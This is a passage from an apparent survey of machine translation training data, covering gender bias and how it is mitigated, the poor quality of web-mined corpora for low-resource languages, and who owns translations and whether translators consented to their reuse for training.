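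That variant improved a lot on people in jobs that fit the stereotype for their gender (from 53.5% to 66.3%) but hardly at all on people in jobs that don't (from 44.3% to 44.5%). This is probably because a corpus with as many women as men can still describe the women mostly in traditionally female jobs. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) similarly objects that this kind of balancing ignores differences in how texts portray men and women. The handcrafted sentences avoid this problem because every profession appears once with each gender.

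### Labeling the gender

Balanced sentences can teach a system to use the clues in a text, but "I am a teacher" contains no clue to the speaker's gender. A label can supply it. The developer labels each training example "masculine" or "feminine", and the user chooses a label when translating. "I am a teacher" then becomes *Soy profesor* with the masculine label and *Soy profesora* with the feminine one.

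The largest test is from Microsoft (Bansal, Joshi and colleagues, 2025, *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems*). The researchers started from a system that translates spoken English into Spanish and Italian text. It had been trained on about 90 million utterances, with target text from Microsoft's own translation service, which mostly used masculine forms whoever was speaking. The researchers selected two million utterances containing words like "I" or "my", half from men and half from women, and had GPT-4 write a masculine and a feminine version of each translation. In Italian, for example, a man would say *mi sono sentito bene* ("I felt good") and a woman *mi sono sentita bene*. GPT-4 got the speaker's gender right 94% of the time in Spanish and 93% in Italian.

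They first fine-tuned the system without labels, so that it had to infer the speaker's gender from the voice. The share of Spanish gendered words with the correct gender rose from 10% to 87% for women speaking and fell from 98.6% to 96.9% for men. BLEU rose from 32.6 to 36.5 on women's speech, because more of the gendered words were now correct, and it fell from 33.8 to 33.1 on men's.

A second version had labels for masculine, feminine and automatic. It produced feminine Spanish forms 89% of the time with the feminine label and masculine forms 90% of the time with the masculine label, regardless of the speaker. With the automatic label, accuracy for women was 81%, six points lower than in the version without labels. Bansal and colleagues included the labels because voice is a poor guide to gender for transgender people, non-binary people and children.

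One gender label per sentence isn't enough for "The doctor told the nurse that she had been busy," which mentions two people. In 2020 Stafanovics and colleagues labeled individual English words with the grammatical gender of their translations. Naik and colleagues report that this raised WinoMT accuracy by up to 25 points. But the method required labeling the corpus and training from scratch, and at translation time another program had to work out whom "she" refers to. *Fine-grained Gender Control in Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same idea to LLMs, pairing each sentence with a list that assigns every person in it one of two genders, masculine or feminine.

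Labeling gender well takes a lot of work. *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026) gives annotators of English text a third label for people whose gender is ambiguous, and numbers each person so that the labels can be followed through a sentence. Under its rules, even a first name generally counts as ambiguous.

### Neutral translations

Another option is to train on translations that don't choose a gender. Finnish *hän* means both "he" and "she", but *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, 2025) reports that in February 2025 DeepL and Google Translate still translated *Hän on lääkäri. Hän on sairaanhoitaja* as "He is a doctor. She is a nurse."

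Zahraei and Emami (2025), in *Translate With Care*, built such a dataset for six languages without grammatical gender, including Finnish, Turkish and Persian. One Finnish example mentions a Muslim king and a Christian queen, then continues *Hän on avulias ja ystävällinen*. Nothing shows which of the two is meant, so the English translation is "One is helpful and kind." Other sentences contain a clue that settles the gender, so the system also has to learn when "he" or "she" is right. The researchers fine-tuned the dedicated translation model mBART-50 on 1,810 sentences, which they expanded to 5,430 by rearranging them. Fine-tuning raised the share of test cases in which it chose the right pronoun from about 16% to 87.6%, compared with 35.4% for a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 22.8% for Google Translate. However, mBART-50's BLEU score on ordinary sentences from OPUS fell from 15 to 13, and a second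 quality measure fell in all six languages.

The comparison with GPT-4 is less impressive than it looks. GPT-4 was right in 89% of the sentences with a clue, which make up about 40% of the dataset, so it must have got almost all the others wrong. The expected answer in those was "one", which few English speakers would write. Zahraei and Emami chose it because "they" can be plural, and they accept that it may sound unnatural. Their experiment is good evidence that a few thousand sentences can teach a model a convention, but it isn't evidence that this convention is the right one.

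Neutral wording is harder in Spanish or Italian, where a writer has to rephrase the sentence or use new endings such as *profesore*. Savoldi and colleagues report that LLMs can produce neutral Italian when given instructions and a few examples, though some models do it much better than others. Of the 133 papers in their review, 105 treat gender as binary. All the swapping and balancing experiments above do the same, so even a perfectly balanced corpus of that kind would leave out non-binary people.

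### How filtering can put the bias back

Developers often use quality estimation models to score sentence pairs and decide which to keep. The developers of Tower, the LLM family whose masculine default Manna and colleagues measured, do this. In *Watching the Watchers*, Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024) tested eleven such models on professional translations from English that differ only in gender. When the English left the gender open, most models scored the masculine version higher than the feminine one. Most also scored neutral translations below gendered ones.

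A cutoff can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in what survives. With an Italian test set and a typical cutoff of 0.8, the scoring model CometKiwi 23 XXL would keep 75% of the masculine translations and 63% of the feminine ones. If the same rates held for a corpus with equal numbers of each, 54% of what remained would be masculine. A corpus that started at four to one, the ratio that Derner and colleagues found in Europarl's Spanish, would end up at

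$$4 \times \frac{75}{63} \approx 4.8$$

to one. Filtering before swapping would avoid some of this, because both halves of each swapped pair would then reach the training set.

The models also make mistakes when the English source does state the gender. Ten of the eleven preferred the wrong form more often for women than for men. When the only clue to gender was in the previous sentence, GPT-4o made 2.6 times as many errors for women as for men.

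Zaranis and colleagues didn't train a translation system on filtered data, so the effect of filtering on translations is an inference. In their closest experiment, TowerInstruct produced 50 candidate translations per sentence and a scoring model picked one. An older CometKiwi model slightly increased the surplus of masculine forms, from 45.7 to 46.8 on their measure, while CometKiwi 23 XXL reduced it to 43.5. A scoring model that would filter out more feminine translations can apparently still improve the gender balance when it chooses among candidates.

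Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *FairQE*, try to correct the scores. Their system uses an LLM, GPT-4.1-mini, to find words in the sentence pair that involve a person's gender and to write masculine, feminine or neutral alternatives to the translation. An ordinary scoring model then scores all the versions, and the LLM gives a score of its own. The more the ordinary scores seem to depend on gender, the more the final score relies on the LLM. If $B$ measures that dependence, the LLM's share of the final score is

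$$w = \frac{B}{1+B}$$

For sentences with no stated gender, $B$ is five times the gap between the highest and lowest scores. A gap of 0.02 therefore gives the LLM about 9% of the weight, and a gap of 0.2 gives it half.

With an older CometKiwi model as the ordinary scorer, the average score of feminine translations rose from 98.5% to 99.4% of the masculine average. Where the English stated the gender, the system scored the correct Hindi translation higher 74% of the time, up from 55%. Its scores also agreed better with human judgments of general quality. Neutral translations still scored below gendered ones in all three languages tested, at 97% to 98% of the gendered score with CometKiwi and up to 99.5% with another scorer.

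Jang and colleagues tested FairQE as a scorer but did not use it to filter a corpus. Filtering would be expensive because it takes at least one LLM call per sentence pair, and OPUS has more than 100 billion pairs.

### Asking the user instead

Savoldi and colleagues doubt that any single technical fix will work. Of the papers they reviewed, 51 propose a remedy, but no remedy is clearly the best. They favor giving more attention to what individual users want, since people can reasonably disagree about the best translation when the source leaves gender open.

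Google Translate and DeepL already offer both a masculine and a feminine translation for simple sentences. This avoids guessing but quickly becomes unwieldy. "The professor helped the kid" has four Spanish versions if each person can be masculine or feminine, and nine with a neutral form as well. Asking users to specify gender works well when they are translating their own words, but a person reading a foreign news story often doesn't know whether the doctor in it is a woman.

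A system that offers a choice of gender still needs better data, because it has to write the feminine version well. Bansal and colleagues needed two million rewritten utterances before their feminine setting worked.

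## Which languages and viewpoints do the corpora misrepresent?

Most of the gender experiments above pair English with a large European language, because those languages have enough parallel text. Most of the world's languages, of which there are about 7,000, have almost none. For the small languages that do appear in the corpora, much of the text is scripture, machine output or not in the language at all.

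### How unevenly the text is spread

*Survey of Low-Resource Machine Translation* (Haddow et al., 2022) compares how many sentence pairs with English OPUS held for three languages in September 2021. French, with about 267 million speakers, had 280 million pairs, or roughly one per speaker. Burmese, with 30 million speakers, had 700,000. Fon, which about two million people speak, mostly in Benin, had 35,000, or roughly one for every 57 speakers.

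The Fon figure has since grown at least 26-fold. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) counts 915,489 English–Fon pairs in the web-mined NLLB corpus alone (Fongbe is another name for Fon). But the researchers checked 50 sampled pairs and found corrupted characters, sentences in the wrong language and an average quality of 2.94 out of 5. They had used these pairs as the correct answers in a translation test, so a system could lose points for translating properly.

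Text on the web is also spread unevenly across languages. For *A New Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies*, de Gibert, Nail and colleagues (2024) extracted text from 1.85 petabytes of web crawls and kept the 77 languages with the most text. English had 77.5 terabytes, about 35,000 times as much as Esperanto, the smallest of the 77, which had 2.2 gigabytes.

A translation system can be useless for a language with too little training data. Tiedemann (2021), in *The Development of a Comprehensive Data Set for Systematic Studies*, trained a single system to translate between Uralic and Slavic languages. It scored 46.2 BLEU from Estonian to Russian, a pair with seven million examples. Mari, a Uralic language of Russia, had fewer than 4,000 examples. The score from Mari to Russian was 1.7, even though scarce examples were repeated up to 50 times during training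 and Mari shared the model with related languages.

### What readers found in the corpora

The largest check of mined text is *Quality at a Glance* by Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021). They recruited 51 volunteers from language technology research, who together knew roughly 70 languages well, to read up to 100 random lines from each of 205 single-language portions of five datasets. CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix, which pairs sentences from different language editions of Wikipedia, are parallel datasets. OSCAR and mC4 contain unpaired web text.

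The volunteers labeled each line as a correct translation (or, in the unpaired sets, usable text), a wrong translation, text in another language, or not language at all. They were told to be lenient. When nobody knew the language, a volunteer used dictionaries and web searches. On a subset of CCAligned, these non-speakers agreed with speakers 79% of the time on whether a line was usable.

Fifteen of the 205 portions had no usable lines in the sample, and in 87 fewer than half the lines were usable. Among the parallel datasets, those 87 included 44 of the 65 languages checked in CCAligned and 19 of the 20 in WikiMatrix. Kreutzer and colleagues deliberately included the smallest languages, so these proportions don't describe the datasets as a whole. In CCAligned, 29% of lines were correct when every language counted equally, but 54% were correct when languages were weighted by size. A developer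 who looks only at the overall average, or tests only on big languages, will miss the poor quality of the data for smaller ones.

Wrong labels were common too. On average, between 3% and 16% of a portion's lines were in the wrong language, depending on the dataset. Most of the "Hawaiian" in mC4 was Twi, a language of Ghana, and much of the "Shona" was Kinyarwanda. Kreutzer and colleagues also checked the language codes, this time including JW300, and found 83 portions with nonstandard or wrong codes. Of these, 70 were in JW300, where 48 portions had sign language codes but contained text in other languages, mostly English or Spanish. The "Zambian Sign Language" portion was English paired with itself. Kreutzer and colleagues warn of "representation washing", in which a long list of languages suggests progress that the data doesn't support.

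Haddow and colleagues explain why mining fails for small languages in particular. Suppose a program searches ten million sentences for translations, finds every real one, and wrongly accepts 1% of the rest. (These numbers are only for illustration.) If a million of the sentences have a real translation, the program also accepts 90,000 wrong ones, and 92% of the resulting corpus is correct. If only 10,000 have one, it accepts 99,900 wrong ones, and the share that is correct falls to

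$$\frac{10{,}000}{10{,}000 + 99{,}900} \approx 9\%$$

The comparison assumes that the program is equally accurate in both cases. In practice it is usually less accurate for the small language, because the tools that identify languages and match sentences were trained on little text in it.

Many of the wrong pairs look correct at a glance. Kreutzer and colleagues found an English sentence naming Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK paired with a Dutch one naming Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. A system that learns from such pairs may produce fluent translations with the wrong names or dates.

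Later audits allow some comparison over time. Van Noord, Esplà-Gomis and colleagues (*Quality Beyond A Glance*, 2025) paid professionals to read 200 pairs per language from four crawled corpora, in up to eleven European languages. Ranathunga, de Silva and colleagues (*Quality Does Matter*, 2024) hired 15 translators for Sinhala and Tamil. Signoroni and Rychlý (*Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, 2026) audited Lombard, which has about 3.5 million speakers in northern Italy and southern Switzerland.

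| Corpus | Audit | Languages | Acceptable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMatrix | Kreutzer and colleagues | 20 | 24% |
| CCAligned | Kreutzer and colleagues | 65 | 29% |
| CCAligned | van Noord and colleagues | 9 | 31% |
| CCMatrix | van Noord and colleagues | 8 | 38% |
| ParaCrawl | Kreutzer and colleagues | 21 | 76% |
| ParaCrawl | van Noord and colleagues | 5 | 51% |
| MaCoCu, second version | van Noord and colleagues | 11 | 64% |
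| NLLB, random sample | Ranathunga and colleagues | Sinhala | 44% |
| NLLB, random sample | Signoroni and Rychlý | Lombard | 1% |

Much of the gap between the two ParaCrawl figures probably comes from their different standards. Kreutzer and colleagues accepted menu items and other boilerplate if the translation was correct, while van Noord and colleagues rejected all such text, as well as translations with missing content.

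Corpus builders can improve quality with better tools and methods. When MaCoCu's developers reprocessed the same crawled pages with improved tools, the acceptable share rose from 46% to 64%. Koehn (2024), in *Neural Methods for Aligning Large-Scale Parallel Corpora from the Web*, used newer mining methods to build corpora for nine national languages of South and East Asia. For most of these languages, the new corpora gave better translations than the existing OPUS data.

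However, developers don't always have a strong reason to clean their corpora. Van Noord and colleagues trained systems on each corpus, and the full CCMatrix, noisy but by far the largest, gave the best result for seven of the eight languages it covered. When they cut the corpora to equal size, MaCoCu matched or beat CCMatrix for every language but Bulgarian. Small languages don't have enough text for size to make up for noise.

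Even the newest corpora can contain far less usable text than their size suggests. NLLB lists 8.7 million English–Lombard pairs, more than two for every Lombard speaker, but a native speaker who read 100 of them found only one usable. Because the sample is so small, the true share could be several percent, but the corpus would still be almost entirely noise.

### When scripture is the main source

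The Bible exists in more than 1,000 languages (Palen-Michel, Kim and Lignos, 2022, *Multilingual Open Text Release 1*). In 2021 all 35,000 English–Fon pairs in OPUS came from JW300, the Jehovah's Witness corpus, and religious text still made up 32% of a newer Fon sample. By comparison, linguists classified between 3% and 6% of 10,000 English sentences from CCMatrix as religious (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024, *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*).

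Palen-Michel and colleagues object to the Bible as a source because it covers a narrow range of subjects, often uses an older form of the language, and takes the perspective of its religion. An English system trained only on the King James Bible would address people as "thou" and would not learn modern words such as "password". Software menus, the other common source for small languages, contain such words but few whole sentences.

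Filtering a corpus by sentence similarity can increase its share of religious text. Ranathunga and colleagues ranked the sentence pairs in each corpus by how closely the two sides matched according to LASER-3, a neural network for comparing sentences across languages. Among the 25,000 highest-scoring English–Sinhala pairs in NLLB, 80% were correct, against 44% in a random sample. A system trained on these top pairs outperformed one trained on a human-curated corpus. But the top pairs were predominantly religious, although NLLB's developers present the corpus as general text. Ranathunga and colleagues warn that a system trained on these pairs might struggle with contemporary language.

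They also found Bible verses paired with Buddhist scripture. The two can be similar enough in style and vocabulary for a program that looks for similar sentences to pair them by mistake. Most Sinhala speakers are Buddhists, so a system trained on such pairs could replace the words of their scripture with Christian ones.

The best-known failure blamed on scripture involves Google Translate. In 2018 the news site Motherboard reported that typing "dog" repeatedly and translating it from Maori to English produced a warning about the end times and the return of Jesus. One researcher whom Motherboard consulted thought that Google might have trained on religious texts for languages with little other material. That would fit how these systems work, because meaningless input leads them to produce text like that in their training data, which for some languages may be scripture. Google blamed the nonsensical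 input. It doesn't publish its training data, so outsiders can't determine the cause.

News is one alternative. Palen-Michel and colleagues collected 2.8 million articles in 44 languages from Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster. In 13 of those languages, the collection has more text than Wikipedia. However, almost none of it is paired with translations, and it reflects the broadcaster's own perspective, though Palen-Michel and colleagues point to laws and a journalistic code that protect the broadcaster's independence.

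### Machine translations mined as human ones

Pages published in two languages are often machine-translated, but web mining collects them as human translations. A site owner who wants more visitors can machine-translate every page into dozens of languages for very little money. When these pages enter a corpus, the next translation system trains on the output of an earlier one. If the earlier system translated every doctor as male, the new corpus contains those sentences as if people had written them.

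Thompson and colleagues estimated how common this is by counting how many languages each sentence appears in. They took the sentence pairs in CCMatrix and joined those that share a sentence. If "hello" is paired with Spanish *hola* and also with Portuguese *olá*, the three form one group. Of the resulting 6.4 billion distinct sentences in 90 languages, 57.1% belonged to groups of three or more languages.

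Sentences that appear in larger groups of languages tend to have worse translations. An automatic quality score averaged 74.5 for sentences in two languages and 68.3 for those in eight or more, and it fell in all eight translation directions tested. Thompson and colleagues conclude that most of the large groups come from machine translation. Large groups are more common in languages with little data. A sentence in one of the ten languages with the least data belonged to a group of 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 for the ten with the most.

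A text's appearance in many languages is weak evidence of machine translation, since human translators put EU law into 24. The argument therefore depends on the quality scores, which cover only English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese because the scoring model is most reliable for those languages. Extending the result to small languages is an inference, but ParaCrawl's developers gave Thompson and colleagues some evidence for it. They said that simple rules against common website translation plug-ins remove most of the sentence pairs they collect in small languages that popular translation systems support.

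Thompson and colleagues also found that LASER, the model that matched the sentences in CCMatrix, scored machine translations as closer to the source text than professional human translations, by about 2.8 percentage points on average. A mining program that keeps the highest-scoring pairs will therefore tend to favor machine translations.

The translated content is also skewed. Conversation and opinion made up 22.5% of the English sentences that exist in two languages but 40.1% of those that exist in eight or more. The researchers looked up 100 sentences from the second group and found that most came from quickly written articles on subjects such as being taken more seriously at work or tips for new boat owners. The articles seemed to have been written in English, probably to earn advertising money. Much of the web text in a small language may therefore cover topics chosen to earn advertising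 money in English.

The crawls behind CCMatrix ended in February 2020, before chatbots made fluent text in many languages almost free to produce. Newer crawls probably contain more machine output, with fewer of the errors by which Thompson and colleagues recognized it.

Small Wikipedias are another source of machine-made text. In the Lombard portion of CulturaX, a large collection of web text, Signoroni and Rychlý classed 93% of the sample as boilerplate, nearly all of it stubs about towns and public transport stations that a bot had generated from a template. These stubs are not translations, but they misrepresent the language in a similar way, because a model trained on them learns the bot's template and very little about how people speak Lombard.

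### Missing dialects and borrowed grammar

A corpus can be entirely in the right language and still leave out the varieties that many of its speakers use. Lombard has no single written standard, and its western and eastern varieties differ in spelling and vocabulary. The native speaker who did the Lombard audit speaks Brescian, an eastern variety. The best parallel corpus in the audit, OLDI Seed, has about 6,000 translated sentences and was almost free of errors, but none of its Lombard was classified as eastern. In FLORES+, the standard test set, the eastern share was 11% to 17%. A system could therefore do well on the test while translating Brescian badly.

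The classification is approximate because Signoroni and Rychlý used a program to recognize the spelling systems, and many sentences were too short or too neutral to place. They also classified spelling, which overlaps with dialect but isn't the same.

Language labels can hide this kind of gap. In Tiedemann's collection, the label "Chinese" includes Mandarin, Cantonese, Wu, Min Nan and classical Chinese. A separate file labels the variety of each sentence, so developers can separate them, but a program assigned those labels and nobody checked them by hand. Kreutzer and colleagues couldn't measure the problem in their audit because it had no category for sentences in the wrong dialect, and they recommend adding one.

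Languages with more training text also influence how a system writes languages with less. Moorkens and Jannet (2026), in *Translation and data ethics*, cite a 2023 study by Isabel Papadimitriou and colleagues, which found that "grammatical structures in higher resource languages bleed into lower-resource languages". It compared a multilingual language model with models trained only on Spanish or only on Greek. The multilingual model was more inclined than the Spanish-only model to include subject pronouns, as English does, where Spanish normally has just *hablo* ("I speak"). The study measured the model's preferences rather than its translations. Spanish also has a lot of text of its own, and the influence of English would probably be stronger on a language with less.

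The way developers build corpora adds to the influence of English. Many pairs between two other languages exist only because someone translated the same English sentence into both. De Gibert and colleagues produced 157 million pairs for 171 language combinations by joining their English corpora wherever they shared an English sentence. Even when such pairs are correct, they cover only what appeared on English pages.

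The bias affects content as well as grammar. Moorkens and Jannet repeat an example in which an LLM, asked for a text in Urdu about breakfast, describes bacon and eggs. They consider this a likely result when more than 90% of the training text is English, as it was for GPT-3. Even if the Urdu is flawless, most Urdu speakers would not eat this breakfast, and some would find it offensive.

### Systems for a thousand languages

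Developers are now trying to cover far more languages than the roughly one hundred that Haddow and colleagues found in research on low-resource translation. De Gibert and colleagues note that Google researchers built a dataset in more than 1,500 languages in 2022 but did not release it, so speakers outside Google can't audit it the way they audited CCAligned and NLLB.

Web mining finds almost nothing for the smallest languages. Researchers instead take translated example sentences from grammars and dictionaries that linguists wrote for other linguists. Giving an LLM this material along with the text to translate can improve translation into languages it hardly saw in training. *Mobilizing the Archive* (2026) concentrates on the step before that, extracting parallel sentences from archival documents, and criticizes earlier projects for saying little about how they did it.

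Linguists' example sentences avoid the worst problems of web mining because a person who knew the language wrote or recorded them. But they are also skewed, because a linguist picks an example to show how a verb ending works, and it may be nothing like what people want to translate.

A claim to cover a thousand languages is also hard to test. The 2021 version of FLORES has translations in 100 languages besides English, and the extended version still covers only a fraction of a thousand. For the rest, speakers have to read the output or the training data. Finding those speakers is harder than the reading, which took Kreutzer and colleagues' volunteers between two minutes and two hours per 100 lines.

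## Who owns a translation, and did the translator agree to its reuse?

A sentence pair used as training data may belong to somebody, and often to more than one party. Copyright can cover the original sentence and its translation separately, and in the EU another right can cover the database that stores them. In commercial translation, these rights mostly end up with the client or the agency, and translators have rarely had a say in whether developers train systems on their work.

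### The rights in one sentence pair

A film script might include the line "Where are you going?", subtitled in Finnish as *Minne olet menossa?* The screenwriter, or the studio that bought the script, holds the copyright in the script. The main international copyright treaty, the *Berne Convention for the Protection of Literary and Artistic Works*, protects translations "as original works without prejudice to the copyright in the original work", so the subtitler has a separate copyright in the Finnish text. The subtitler doesn't need to register it, because the treaty rules out formalities. Unless an exception applies, anyone who copies the whole script with its subtitles needs permission from both owners.

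The studio also has the right to decide who may translate the film. *Open Data Vocabularies for Assigning Usage Rights to Translation Memories* (Lewis, Fatema and colleagues, 2016) summarizes a legal study that Troussel and Debussche wrote for the European Commission in 2014. According to the summary, a translator who works without permission may infringe the author's right but doesn't necessarily lose the copyright in the translation. A fan who subtitles a film without permission may therefore still own the copyright in the subtitles.

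Some parallel text may have no owner. The Berne Convention lets each country decide whether to protect official translations of laws and administrative texts. It also lets countries exclude political speeches, which make up most of Europarl, from protection.

Translators also have moral rights, which they keep even after selling the copyright. They can claim authorship of the work and object to distortions that would harm their reputation. Gow (2007) writes in *You Must Remember This* that these rights matter little for a translation memory because translators often work anonymously.

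### Is one sentence original enough?

Copyright covers only original text, and the threshold for originality varies by jurisdiction. US courts require a minimal degree of creativity, Canadian courts require skill and judgment that go beyond a mechanical exercise, and EU courts ask whether the text is the author's own intellectual creation.

The leading EU ruling on short extracts is *Infopaq International A/S v Danske Dagblades Forening* (2009), from the Court of Justice of the European Communities. Infopaq, a Danish media-monitoring firm, scanned newspapers, searched them for words its customers had chosen, and stored each match with the five words on either side. A publishers' association said Infopaq needed permission. The court ruled that an 11-word extract can count as a partial copy if it expresses the author's own intellectual creation, and left the Danish court to decide whether these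 extracts did. Individual words don't qualify, but a sentence or part of one can.

*Minne olet menossa?* would probably fail this test. The subtitler's main choice was between *olet* and *olette*, and many Finnish translators would have written the same three words. TAUS (2020), in *Language Data Ownership and Copyright in Translation*, gives the translation industry's view that short, commonplace phrases have no protection. (TAUS is an industry organization that deals in translation data.)

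Other sentences leave the translator more choice. Gow lists possible translations of a French counting rhyme, *Un, deux, trois, j'irai dans les bois*. Many people could have produced the literal version, "One, two, three, I am going into the forest". "One, two, three, into the woods I flee" changes the meaning a little to keep the rhyme, and its translator would have a much better claim.

Most segments in a translation memory are more like the subtitle than the rhyme. Corpora are still subject to copyright, however, because developers normally copy whole documents or subtitle files before splitting them into sentences. The Court of Justice of the European Communities also pointed out that many short extracts can add up to long passages that reflect the author's originality. A developer who obtains only scattered sentences would face a weaker case.

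All this extrapolates from a case about newspapers. Moorkens and Lewis wrote in *Research Questions and a Proposal for the Future Governance of Translation Data* (2019) that they knew of no legal test of who owns translation data. Moorkens and Jannet report that the courts still haven't tested whether a translation's originality would support a copyright claim. Even a ruling in translators' favor would protect only the wording. Yamada points out that much of a translator's market value lies in consistent terminology, a feel for style and the handling of ambiguity. A model can learn these, but copyright is poorly suited to protecting them.

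### Who owns a translation memory?

Copyright is one of two ways EU law can protect a database such as a translation memory. It covers an original selection or arrangement of the contents, which few translation memories have. The software stores whatever the translator translates, in a standard format. Matching each sentence to its translation is mechanical, since any two bilingual people would do it the same way. Weeding out unhelpful segments does take skill, but Gow remarks that deleting them also removes the evidence of that work.

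The other protection, the database right, doesn't require originality. *Directive 96/9/EC* (1996) lets the maker of a database stop others from extracting a substantial part of it. The maker must show a substantial investment in "either the obtaining, verification or presentation of the contents". The right lasts 15 years, and each substantial update can renew it.

In 2004 the EU's highest court ruled that investment in creating data doesn't count toward the sui generis database right. The cases concerned lists of football fixtures and horse races. Mondaq's *The ECJ interprets the database sui generis right* explains that the organizers had put their effort into deciding which matches and races would take place, and hardly any into collecting or checking the lists afterward.

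Translation memories have the same weakness. Suppose a translator spends 40 hours on a manual, and an agency employee spends three hours checking the stored segments. Only the three hours of checking count toward the database right, and they count in the agency's favour. Lewis and colleagues think that agencies may have a stronger claim than translators, because agencies assemble and check the memories. Gow doubts that many memories would qualify, since they are by-products of translating.

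By the same reasoning, the makers of a web-mined corpus may have a better claim to the database right than anyone in the translation industry. They invest only in finding, matching and filtering sentences that other people published, which is the kind of investment the directive protects. They would still need to respect any copyright in the sentences, but the database right could protect the organization that collected the translations rather than the people who wrote them.

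### One manual, four stages

Yamada describes four stages at which translations become training data, and a single text can pass through all four. Suppose a German manufacturer pays an agency to translate a washing machine manual into English, and the agency gives the job to a freelancer.

A freelancer signs a contract to translate at a fixed price per word. According to Yamada, most agency contracts also assign the translation memory, and the right to reuse it, to the client or the agency. Clients were already doing this in 2007, when Gow cited Paula Shannon of Lionbridge, a large agency, as saying that they usually take by contract any copyright that a memory might contain. Translators normally receive nothing extra for assigning their copyright.

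Some contracts don't mention the translation memory. The Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI) and the Chartered Institute of Linguists (CIOL), the UK's professional bodies for translators, state in their *ITI & CIOL Response to UK Government's Consultation on Copyright* (February 2025) that a UK freelancer keeps the copyright unless the contract assigns it, while an employee's translations normally belong to the employer. Smith (2012), in slides for translation companies, notes that the EU has no general rule on freelancers, so the contract has to settle ownership.

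In practice, freelancers send the translation memory to the agency whether or not they have agreed to. Moorkens, Lewis and colleagues, in *Translation Resources and Translator Disempowerment* (2016), attribute this to freelancers' dependence on agencies. Surveys found that 77% and 84% of translators were freelancers, and 31% of freelancers worked directly for a single agency. These freelancers are nominally independent but depend on one customer. A freelancer who withholds a memory risks losing the agency's goodwill and perhaps being paid late. Few would take that risk over a file they had always sent before.

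The memory then reduces the freelancer's pay on later jobs, because agencies pay less for sentences that resemble stored ones. Suppose the next manual has 1,000 words, 600 of them in sentences that closely match the memory, and the agency pays 10 cents for a new word and 3 cents for a matched one. The job earns

$$400 \times 0.10 + 600 \times 0.03 = 58$$

dollars instead of 100. (Again, the rates are only for illustration.) The freelancer may be getting a discount applied to their own earlier work.

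At the second stage, the agency trains its own translation engine on the manual, or sells the memory to another company. The freelancer signs nothing new and receives nothing. The agency may also lack the necessary rights. Lewis and colleagues write that a provider needs permission from the owner of the source text, the owner of the translation, and possibly the holder of the database right. In this example the manufacturer owns at least the source text and the translation, but its contract with the agency may have no clause on training. Lewis and colleagues suggest that some agencies would rather not draw clients' attention to what happens to a memory after the project.

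The third stage begins when the manufacturer posts both versions of the manual on its website, where web mining collects them for a public corpus. The freelancer has no contract with the corpus builders or with the developers who download the corpus, and nobody pays for the text. The manufacturer could object, because it owns both. The freelancer has assigned the copyright, so generally couldn't sue, and would also struggle to prove that a particular model had learned from the manual.

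A year later the manufacturer releases a new washing machine. The agency runs the new manual through its engine, which was trained on the old one, and pays the freelancer to correct the output. This fourth stage, post-editing, usually pays less than translating, though in a 2018 survey that Moorkens and Lewis cite, half of the 124 respondents often or always charged by the hour for it. The corrections are valuable training data because they show what the machine got wrong and what it should have written. Some translation software also records how long each correction took and which keys the translator pressed.

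A freelancer's claim to the corrected text depends on how much they changed. ITI and CIOL say that a post-edited translation may qualify for copyright if the editor's contribution is original enough. Lewis and colleagues add that the claim weakens if the machine's output needs very few changes. As the engine improves, partly by learning from corrections, editors have a weaker claim to the result.

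### Agreeing to translate and agreeing to train

The freelancer in this example agreed to translate a manual for a fee and, by custom, to let later translators reuse the work through a translation memory, but never agreed to its use in training a machine translation system.

A translator could reasonably let others consult a translation memory but refuse to let it be used to train a machine translation engine. Moorkens and colleagues note that many translators keep their own memories and seem to accept that others will consult their work, since they consult other people's. A memory is useful mainly for similar texts, so the person who benefits is probably a colleague in the same field. An engine trained on the memory can translate in quite different fields, including for customers who then don't hire a translator.

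If a translator assigned all rights in a broadly worded contract in 2005, the client may well be legally entitled to train a model on the text today, or to license it for training. That does not mean the translator gave informed consent, since hardly anyone in 2005 could have priced a use that did not yet exist in its present form.

Lewis and colleagues proposed recording the permitted uses of a translation memory in the file itself. They matched the permissions in an existing standard for machine-readable licenses to the things people do with translation memories, such as combining or anonymizing them, and proposed an extension that would let an owner allow ordinary reuse but prohibit training. Moorkens and colleagues supported the idea but warned that it still needed legally defensible definitions of both uses.

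Volunteers have usually signed even less. Someone who uploads subtitles to OpenSubtitles.org wants other people to be able to follow the film, and receives no fee that could count as payment for further use. Moorkens and colleagues found no specific legal framework for volunteer or crowdsourced translation, so ownership depends on general copyright law and the website's terms. The position is clearer at Global Voices, which publishes under a Creative Commons license that lets anyone reuse its articles with credit. Its translators can know that strangers may reuse their work, though many may have expected reuse by newspapers and blogs, not model developers. Moorkens and colleagues recommend that volunteer organizations adopt an explicit policy and let volunteers control how others use their translations.

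The case for reusing translations without asking is strongest for those made by public institutions. Drugan and Babych argued in *Shared Resources, Shared Values* (2010) that training on parliamentary and UN texts raises no serious ethical issue, because the public paid for these translations, the institutions always meant everyone to read them, and they contain nothing confidential. This is convincing for salaried staff translators. But public bodies also use outside contractors, and Moorkens and colleagues point out that these contractors may never have learned that EU rules opened the material to commercial reuse. Drugan and Babych also accept that parliamentary and UN texts cover a narrow range of subjects, so developers who rely on them alone get systems that translate other material poorly.

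### What translators ask for

The Society of Authors, a UK union whose members include literary translators, surveyed its members and other authors in January 2024. According to Yamada, more than a third of the translators who responded had lost work because of generative AI, and more than 40% said the value of their income had fallen. Yamada doesn't give the number of translators behind these percentages, and people who had lost work may have been more likely to respond. The figures are nearly three years old. They are good evidence that many translators blamed AI for lost income by early 2024, but a poor estimate of how many AI has affected since.

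Translators' organizations have asked mainly for control over translators' work and information about how it is used. In a 2025 position paper that Yamada summarizes, the International Federation of Translators (FIT), the umbrella body for national associations, says that harvesting public content for training raises copyright questions. It calls for transparency about how developers use data and for respect for intellectual property.

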